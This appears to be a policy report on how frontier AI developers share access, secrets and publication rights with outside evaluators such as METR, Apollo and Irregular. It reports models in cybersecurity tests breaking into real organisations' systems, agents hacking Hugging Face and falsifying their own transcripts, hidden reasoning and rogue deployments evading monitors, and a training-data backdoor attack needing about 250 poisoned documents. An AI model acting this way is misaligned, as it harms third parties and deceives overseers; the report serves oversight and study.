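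Developers can also share this information in a form that is hard to check. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but it doesn't help METR judge whether the internal tests were any good.

Interviews help evaluators find out whether staff follow the written policies. An employee can explain who really approves a release, or mention that a team skips steps under pressure. Evaluators can also ask who wrote a document and what that person stood to gain from it, which helps them decide how much to trust it.

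*Frontier AI Auditing* combines these kinds of access into four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The costs are loose estimates:

| Assurance | Typical work | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks of mostly black-box tests, with some documents and interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
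| Moderate | Months of work with grey-box access and interviews across departments | Sloppy practices and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed models and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

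The "high" level looked very difficult in January 2026, and the "very high" level infeasible. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report among the first audits at the "limited" level. In that review, METR had to assume that Anthropic answered many questions in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process.

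### How long partners have

Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test the models before release, while under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. With so little time, evaluators have to rely on existing tests, and they can rarely adapt those tests to an unfamiliar model or repeat one that failed for technical reasons.

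Commercial testing can be even faster. The security company Irregular reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its typical turnaround for tests is 48 to 72 hours, and that the tests usually involve thousands of simulations on at least two models.

Developers have practical reasons to keep tests short. Their staff have to support the evaluators, and a long evaluation may delay the launch. They may also change the model during the evaluation, so a partner who takes 20 days could end up studying a version that nobody will use. Extra time is therefore most useful when the developer stops changing the model or when the evaluation doesn't depend on a release date.

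### One assessment of four companies

METR chose the second option for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR, the exercise had four steps:

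1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied nonpublic information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly progress was being made.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. They could comment on the draft, but METR did not need their approval.

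METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. In particular, they could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the broad evidence and deep access allowed METR to reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

The companies' information about how they had built their models was especially useful. METR used it to establish that the most capable model at each company could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. An evaluator with only black-box access could have suspected this limit but would have struggled to establish it. Because of the limit, a company that monitors its model's written reasoning has a good chance of noticing a complicated plot. METR staff have also tested Anthropic's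 and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems from inside the companies.

METR had to rely on what the companies told it for other evidence, such as their statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. This matters because a model trained to produce reassuring reasoning might learn to hide its real plans.

The word "intentionally" mattered because, as Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), software faults had caused some of its training runs to use chains of thought by accident. An honest statement about a company's intentions can therefore leave out the fact that an evaluator most needs. To find such an accident independently, METR would have needed access to training records and enough time to search them.

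METR also had to trust each company to identify its most capable model. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an evaluator could check this by accounting for all the company's computing power, but describes the technique as difficult and mainly suited to the higher levels of assurance.

### The right to leave silently

A company could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report for any reason, without a public announcement, until it first approved some of its own nonpublic information for publication. METR wrote the private reports first, so by then the company would already have seen what METR thought of it.

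All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the remaining ones will make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies take part and four have serious weaknesses. If two of those four leave, the public report will show serious weaknesses in two of eight companies (25%) instead of four of ten (40%).

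METR allowed companies to remove or anonymise their nonpublic information, partly to preserve its relationships with them. For the same reason, it challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough. It told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

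These concessions may have been reasonable for a first attempt. Four rival companies had agreed to an assessment with no established template, and some might have refused if they couldn't withdraw without the public knowing. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability and that later assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. Companies have less need to be able to withdraw secretly once they know what to expect.

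### How METR keeps developers' secrets

Each of the four companies had to trust METR not to reveal its secrets to the other three. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information restricted to a particular project. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can use it or read its answers, and they work with a private copy of METR's testing software.

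METR staff use a model's animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows its real name. If the codename is "playful-panda", they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as a company's name in a calendar entry shown on a meeting room's display, or a bet on a public prediction market by someone with inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR logs slips and near misses, and encourages staff to report them.

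METR's employees can reach most of its services only from computers it has approved, and METR limits which programs those computers can run. It tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets continuing feedback from outside experts.

Such rules can keep the people who know most about the state of AI from correcting others' mistakes. For example, METR tells staff not to say informally that no company has a model anywhere near a certain ability, because a listener could infer something about unreleased models. Restricting a project to a few researchers also leaves fewer colleagues who can check their work.

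METR tries to limit this burden by applying its strictest rules only where a leak would do the most harm. For security planning, it sorts company data into four categories: published results, ordinary use of public models, access to unreleased models or hidden reasoning, and highly sensitive facts such as training methods or release dates. Researchers who handle only the first two categories face fewer restrictions. This follows the logic of the threshold model.

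### Two near misses

The separation between categories limited the damage from one of METR's two security incidents in 2026 but partly failed in the other. In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a software fault left the server open to the public for several days. An attacker stole a model access key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the key worked only for publicly available models.

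METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations often use enormous amounts of computing. Free credits let METR avoid paying for access without accepting developers' money, but they also meant it received no bill that might have alerted it. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began searching METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR accidentally made unpublished data in a database readable through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but METR had mistakenly included some sensitive material. An independent researcher reported the flaw and received a reward. METR believes the attackers did not discover the flaw.

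METR has since separated its public website from its internal systems, hired a security lead and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. These are sensible fixes, but they are a growing expense for an organisation funded by donations. If developers demand security close to their own, small evaluators may not be able to afford it, which would leave fewer possible partners.

### Evaluators who work with rivals

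Researchers who move from one developer to another remember what they learned from the first, and codenames and locked computers can't prevent that. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may pass on such know-how without meaning to. For example, a researcher who has seen one company solve a problem may ask the next company better questions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, where a few people see confidential information but take no part in decisions that it could improperly influence. Auditors could also divide the work so that nobody sees every part of a company. Long waiting periods between jobs are hard to impose because few people have the necessary expertise. Someone who recently left a developer could instead do a narrow technical task without leading the audit.

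METR could not have produced the Frontier Risk Report under a complete ban on working with rival companies. A ban that applied only to individual researchers would have allowed the report, but METR would have needed separate teams and someone to combine their findings without passing details between companies. METR limited the risk to the companies' reputations by avoiding prominent comparisons of their capabilities or safety. This made it easier for rivals to take part, but readers learned less about which company had the weakest safeguards.

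### The open connection

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that a failure in its work with an outside partner, Irregular, had harmed organisations that had no part in their agreement. Irregular had built tests of whether Claude models could break into computers. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

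Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

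After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found the three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations.

Responsibility for the safeguards was divided between the two companies:

| Safeguard | Who was responsible | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
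| Isolated test network | Irregular | The machines had internet access |
| Fictional targets | Irregular | One invented company shared its name with a real website |
| Instructions to the model | Anthropic | They wrongly said there was no internet access and did not limit where the model could look |
| Usual protections against misuse | Anthropic | They were off so that the test could measure the model's full ability |
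| Checks of the connection before testing | Both | Neither company found the error |
| Review of logs and transcripts | Both | Neither looked thoroughly enough |

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the companies, and said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Neither side seems to have cheated or cut its contribution to save money, so heavier penalties would probably not have helped. To coordinate better, the partners needed a written record of how each test was set up and a named person to confirm that the network was closed. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

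The two companies' accounts differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to one, while Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of the three incidents. Irregular's focus on the case involving the real website's name may explain the difference, but its summary makes the problem sound narrower than Anthropic's evidence suggests.

Irregular's mistake also affected more than one developer. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's statement that one of its models had exploited a real website because of a faulty Irregular test environment. Developers who use the same evaluator benefit from its experience, but its mistakes can affect several of them at once.

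### What changed afterwards

Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every partner that tests such models with reduced cybersecurity protections to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. Instructions should state what the model must not do rather than what it supposedly cannot do. Partners should monitor each run live and stop it if the model goes beyond its task.

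Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. It has since built a system that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Irregular has expanded its human review of test runs and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

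Better containment deals with only part of the problem. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. By the end of August it described them as both. One model had identified its target as real and carried on, while another had wrongly reasoned that the real internet was part of the simulation.

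A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute supports the later assessment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to attack a real software project, even though it recognised that this could harm a real person. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so closing an accidental connection would not have prevented the attempt.

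Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material to share with METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another test built by the same partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, and found no further cases of similar severity. Preparing for outside review had led Anthropic to the fourth incident before METR examined the records. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for an independent investigation, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

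The new practices will be hard to follow under short deadlines. Anthropic wants partners to check that every task is solvable and, ideally, to spend a long time testing the environment's defences before an evaluation begins. A company with 48 to 72 hours for the whole job can't do that unless it prepares the environment well in advance or the developer gives it more time.

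## Who decides what outside partners may publish?

A partner that tests only a released model can usually publish whatever it finds. Once it has seen unreleased models and training records, much of what it could report is the developer's confidential information, and the developer will want a say in what it publishes. By December 2026, the strongest agreements left the conclusions to the partner and let the developer remove only certain facts, while the weakest barred the partner from publishing anything without permission.

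### Four kinds of publication terms

From weakest to strongest for the partner, the main options are:

- Consent: the partner may publish only if the developer agrees. The developer doesn't have to refuse openly, because it can simply fail to answer.
- Review with a right to delay: the developer reads the draft and may hold it back for a fixed time, perhaps to repair a weakness before attackers learn of it. The partner publishes when the time runs out. If the contract sets no time limit, the developer can delay forever.
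- Redaction of listed categories: the partner publishes without permission, but the developer may first remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data.
- Contestable redaction: the developer may still remove that information, but the partner may tell readers about the removal and say whether it was justified.

A developer's right to redact can amount to a veto if it covers enough categories of information. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information included the partner's own work product. A developer that may redact everything under such a definition can remove a report's findings without refusing consent to publish it.

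Unjustified removals become embarrassing for a developer when the evaluator can contest them publicly. Suppose that keeping a training method secret is worth 10 to the developer, and keeping a mistake out of a report is worth 5. The evaluator complains publicly only about removals it considers unjustified, and a complaint harms the developer by 8. The developer will remove the training method, which draws no complaint, and leave the mistake in, since removing it would gain 5 and lose 8.

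But if hiding the mistake were worth 20, the developer would remove any mention of it and accept the complaint. The right to complain is therefore least useful for the most damaging facts. An evaluator also needs to be free to publish its conclusion when it has to leave out the evidence.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation but did not specify how evaluators should work.

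Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters did not report similar progress at OpenAI.

Reuters also saw a contract showing that developers can already bar some evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Technology companies routinely put such clauses in their contracts with other firms, but evaluators, unlike most of those firms, are expected to tell the public whether their customer's product is dangerous.

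Both companies disputed the account, but only in part. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, so it may have fitted some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. A company that can redact a report can still remove its most important paragraph.

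The people who spoke to Reuters may have had a stake in the talks, and outsiders can't check what they said. The terms that the companies and their evaluators have since published are better evidence.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was sorting its evaluators into three tiers, Reuters reported. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can contest in public. Those in the top tier also get access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

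METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling its employees they may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

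CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists much the same subjects as examples of what Anthropic may redact. If Anthropic redacts only these, it will have little to remove, because METR should not have received the material. Disputes are more likely over computing power and training methods, which Anthropic also considers commercially sensitive and which an evaluator may need to discuss.

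SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

A trial period is reasonable, since a new evaluator might misunderstand the company's systems or publish something that helps a terrorist. But Anthropic and SecureBio will be judging each other. An evaluator that hopes for promotion may hesitate to write a harsh report, and if it does write one, Anthropic can refuse to approve the report.

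Some evidence suggests that uncomfortable findings can be published. METR has published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October 2026. This is probably the report that, according to Boise State Public Radio, raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It gave each a separate task, under different terms.

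Apollo is studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them.

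A stricter rule applies to information from employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and honest mistakes. It also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that employees are best placed to provide. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an employee to complain to them about management in private.

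METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope.

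Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because the public has no other way to learn about those models. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would get deeper access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

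Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training. It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI's announcement adds that it can ask assessors to delay publication. This is weaker than a right to delay it, but a partner that wants another agreement may find it hard to refuse.

| Agreement | Access | Approval to publish | Redaction | Delay |
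|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigation | Required | Anthropic can withhold approval | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | Not required | Evaluator may contest it in public | None reported |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Not required | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may contest it in public | None reported |
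| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training records and staff | Not required, except for unconfirmed statements by employees | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | OpenAI may ask |
| OpenAI and METR | One large training run | Not required | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models and alignment tests | Not required, but no results about internal-only models | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask |
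| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal workings of models in training | Not required | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask |

All three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to bargain after what Altman had said.

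The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support what they say about access. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they assess. That may be true of the claims OpenAI selected, but as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

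### How METR and Redwood wrote the Hugging Face report

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of how a developer and its evaluators decide what a report may say. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of the work in general language, and that OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public.

They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Publication took four weeks:

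| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29–31 July | On the first visit, the investigators start with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI has selected and later receive about 200 more. The full record of the agents' message board arrives late on the last day. |
| 1–2 August | They submit a draft saying that they cannot draw confident conclusions from such incomplete data, then revise it after OpenAI's comments. |
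| 3 August | They propose a broader collection of data, but offer to go ahead without it if they can describe the gaps. OpenAI chooses the faster option. |
| 5–7 August | On the second visit, they find that their transcripts cover only a minority of the activity related to the attack. They say so in a new draft. |
| 12 August | OpenAI repeats the analysis, puts the coverage at about 30% and invites them back to see a fuller set. |
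| 15–19 August | They receive about 1,200 transcripts on the third visit and rewrite the report again. |
| 20–24 August | OpenAI sends two rounds of edits and redactions. |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their report on the same day as OpenAI's own. |

The investigators' right to describe gaps in the evidence may have helped them close those gaps. If they had published the draft of 7 August, readers would have learned that OpenAI had supplied less than half of the relevant records. OpenAI might have collected the rest anyway, but the possibility of publication gave it a good reason to do so quickly.

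The extra time improved the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also sampled 100 messages from the board and matched 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. A report published on the original schedule would have missed the falsification, so the delay benefited the public as well as OpenAI.

OpenAI's redactions were extensive but mostly visible. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators replaced others with marked paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, parts of several agents' names, and the method behind an estimate of missing activity, along with the investigators' reasons for considering that estimate too high. Readers can't check the estimate, although the investigators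 reached a compatible result in another way.

The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers have the investigators' word that any unmarked redactions are minor. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and readers cannot see those changes.

The investigators admitted that their fear of discouraging future invitations had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. They did not say which passages it affected, so readers can't correct for it.

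OpenAI had also limited what the report could cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. The formal window began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from the July week. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This was worth asking, though the answer could shift some blame from the models to the test.

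OpenAI read the investigators' drafts while preparing its own 37-page report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication. OpenAI could therefore decide how to present the incident knowing what the investigators would say.

In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the investigators got much more evidence than OpenAI first offered, and they published its limitations.

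OpenAI had set tighter terms when METR and Redwood red-teamed its monitoring system, a project that overlapped with this investigation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

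Keeping the attacks secret was sensible, because the report described working ways to evade a safeguard. It is less clear why the evaluators could not say that OpenAI had removed something, since an attacker would gain little from knowing that a summary leaves out a paragraph.

### What METR's reviews disclose about redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give readers some help judging what Anthropic has removed. In March 2026, METR (2026) commented on five redactions in the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, each marked by a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR would have relabelled the public safety redaction to mention Anthropic's own security too.

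METR concluded that publishing any of the five withheld passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one of them. Because METR had read the withheld text, its conclusion is good evidence that a developer can protect real secrets without misleading people.

METR's next review concerned the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic's report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey of how staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) acknowledges that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

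Because the developer writes the risk report, it can avoid arguments about redaction by leaving sensitive material out of the first draft. Readers can see a redaction but may not notice when a summary leaves out an awkward detail. A reviewer who assesses only the marked redactions will miss these omissions.

METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and explained the differences in an appendix. Readers can therefore compare METR's views before and after Anthropic revised its argument. Other evaluators could easily do the same. This would have been especially useful for the Hugging Face report, which went through several private drafts.

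In October 2026, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from Anthropic's August risk report, and in November it reviewed the section on automated AI research. In such reviews, withheld evidence matters most when it would change a reader's mind.

METR based part of this judgement on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

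METR was still free to tell the public that the withheld examples had lowered its confidence. An evaluator that may publish its conclusions but not the evidence can therefore correct a false impression, though readers have to take its word for it.

### The case for secrecy and the evaluators' demands

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, and they would show evaluators less if evaluators could publish everything they saw. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its safety information would help malicious users, while other information, such as its training methods and computing power, would help competitors. It therefore offers evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

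The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. A developer may regard the details of how it rewards a model during training as valuable property, while an evaluator may need those details to explain why the model has learned to deceive. The two can disagree in good faith about whether to publish them.

Evaluators set out their own terms on 18 September in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, broad access and protection from retaliation, and to be transparent about their methods, findings, access and the wider terms of the work. They also say an evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings. By mid-October, more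 than 200 researchers had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

METR made narrower proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's agreement with Anthropic largely meets these requests. Reuters quotes METR's promise that its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations". Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides for openness about redactions but is weaker on private interviews.

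Most of these demands would not force a developer to reveal a trade secret. It could keep its training methods out of a report and still let the evaluator say that something was missing, how much it mattered and whether the removal seemed justified. A developer with good reasons for its redactions would lose very little by allowing this. The demand for private interviews is harder to accept, because an employee might reveal secrets that the evaluator had no need to know. But evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements, and the developer can still redact what they write.

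### When the developer chooses the evaluator

Even when evaluators have a right to publish, a developer can choose a lenient one. The pollution auditors in Gujarat could send their findings straight to the regulator, yet many reported false results when the plants they inspected chose and paid them. An evaluator who has low standards, or who hopes to be useful to the developer in other ways, may never write anything the developer wants to remove.

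Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have chosen only lenient evaluators. METR published its Hugging Face report in August and its findings about OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI still signed a new agreement with it in November. Anthropic did not give METR employee-like access until October. A better test of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism is whether it would renew that access after a harsh report.

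OpenAI's influence is easier to see in which questions it allowed METR to study. METR asked for a broad survey of misalignment but got to study only one training run. Readers know this because METR had described what it wanted and OpenAI admitted the difference. Evaluators could routinely publish the questions they asked to study alongside the ones the developer accepted. The developer could still refuse questions, but readers would know which ones it refused.

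METR can afford to turn down an agreement because it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and takes no fees from developers. It still needs their cooperation, because donors can't buy it access to unreleased models. Smaller groups may depend on developers for both money and access. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay evaluators and said they needed a viable business model.

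Commercial evaluators may also want to please a developer because it could buy them. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but another firm's owners might be more open to an offer and word their findings to please the developer.

The open letter calls on developers to use several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. If two evaluators studied the same question, a lenient one would risk being contradicted by the other. OpenAI has appointed four evaluators, but their tasks are mostly different, so readers will have few chances to compare their judgement.

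Journalists would probably notice if a developer stopped inviting METR. A little-known evaluator on its first contract lacks that protection, and at Anthropic it would also need approval to publish. If Anthropic refused and did not invite the evaluator back, the public might never learn that its report existed.

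## How do joint research projects and tests between rival developers work?

An evaluator's report can embarrass the developer, so the two sides often argue about what it may include. Partners in joint research have less to argue about. If Anthropic and a government institute discover a weakness that many language models share, the finding reflects no worse on Anthropic than on its competitors, and all of them can use it. The partners still have to decide who supplies the models, computers and staff. If they compete for the same customers, they also have to comply with antitrust law, which limits what rivals may agree on.

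### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents that teach a model to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears in its input. This hidden flaw is called a backdoor. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so they seemed harder to attack.

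Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish into the training data. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, the largest model would require about 155,000 documents of the same length.

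Of the 13 authors, six worked at the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), four at the UK AI Security Institute and three at Anthropic. The two institutes ran the early experiments that suggested the idea. Anthropic then trained the 72 models, which was probably the most expensive part. The AI Security Institute ran most of the smaller experiments, using models that outsiders could already obtain or rent: the nonprofit EleutherAI's Pythia, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Pythia experiments ran on Baskerville, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Birmingham.

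The work did not require Anthropic's secrets. The researchers attacked small models built for the purpose and models from other organisations, so a leak would have done Anthropic little harm. Each team could also finish its own part without waiting for the others, much as Ramtron and Fujitsu could under their pooling contract.

Publishing the result was riskier, because attackers could learn that their task was easier than they had thought. Souly and colleagues released the finding but not their code or data. They argued that publicity helps defenders more, since the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can inspect its data and model afterwards. They also demonstrated only part of a real attack. Further training on clean text weakened one kind of backdoor, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the safety training that developers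 add before release.

### Research on a developer's own model

Apollo depended much more on OpenAI when the two studied scheming. They tried their training method on o3, which outsiders can use but can't copy, so Apollo could not have done the same work alone.

That project may complicate Apollo's current role as one of OpenAI's assessors, because Apollo has to look for the same behaviour. If OpenAI has adopted the method, Apollo is partly assessing its own work. The evaluators' open letter objects to evaluators doing other significant business with developers, but it is debatable whether joint research counts as such business.

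A developer can also support individual researchers. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led a project with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, on model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between two of its principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Anthropic reports that models from four developers responded very differently to many of the scenarios, and that even models from the same company disagreed. The researchers also found contradictions in the specification they examined. Studies like this mainly use models' answers, which any customer can buy, so they put few secrets at risk.

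Other researchers only need access to a model. Developers often provide it free, as OpenAI did for METR's Hugging Face investigation. A researcher who relies on free access may have to stop if the developer withdraws it. Access can also come with secrecy requirements, although OpenAI has exempted some academic work on released models.

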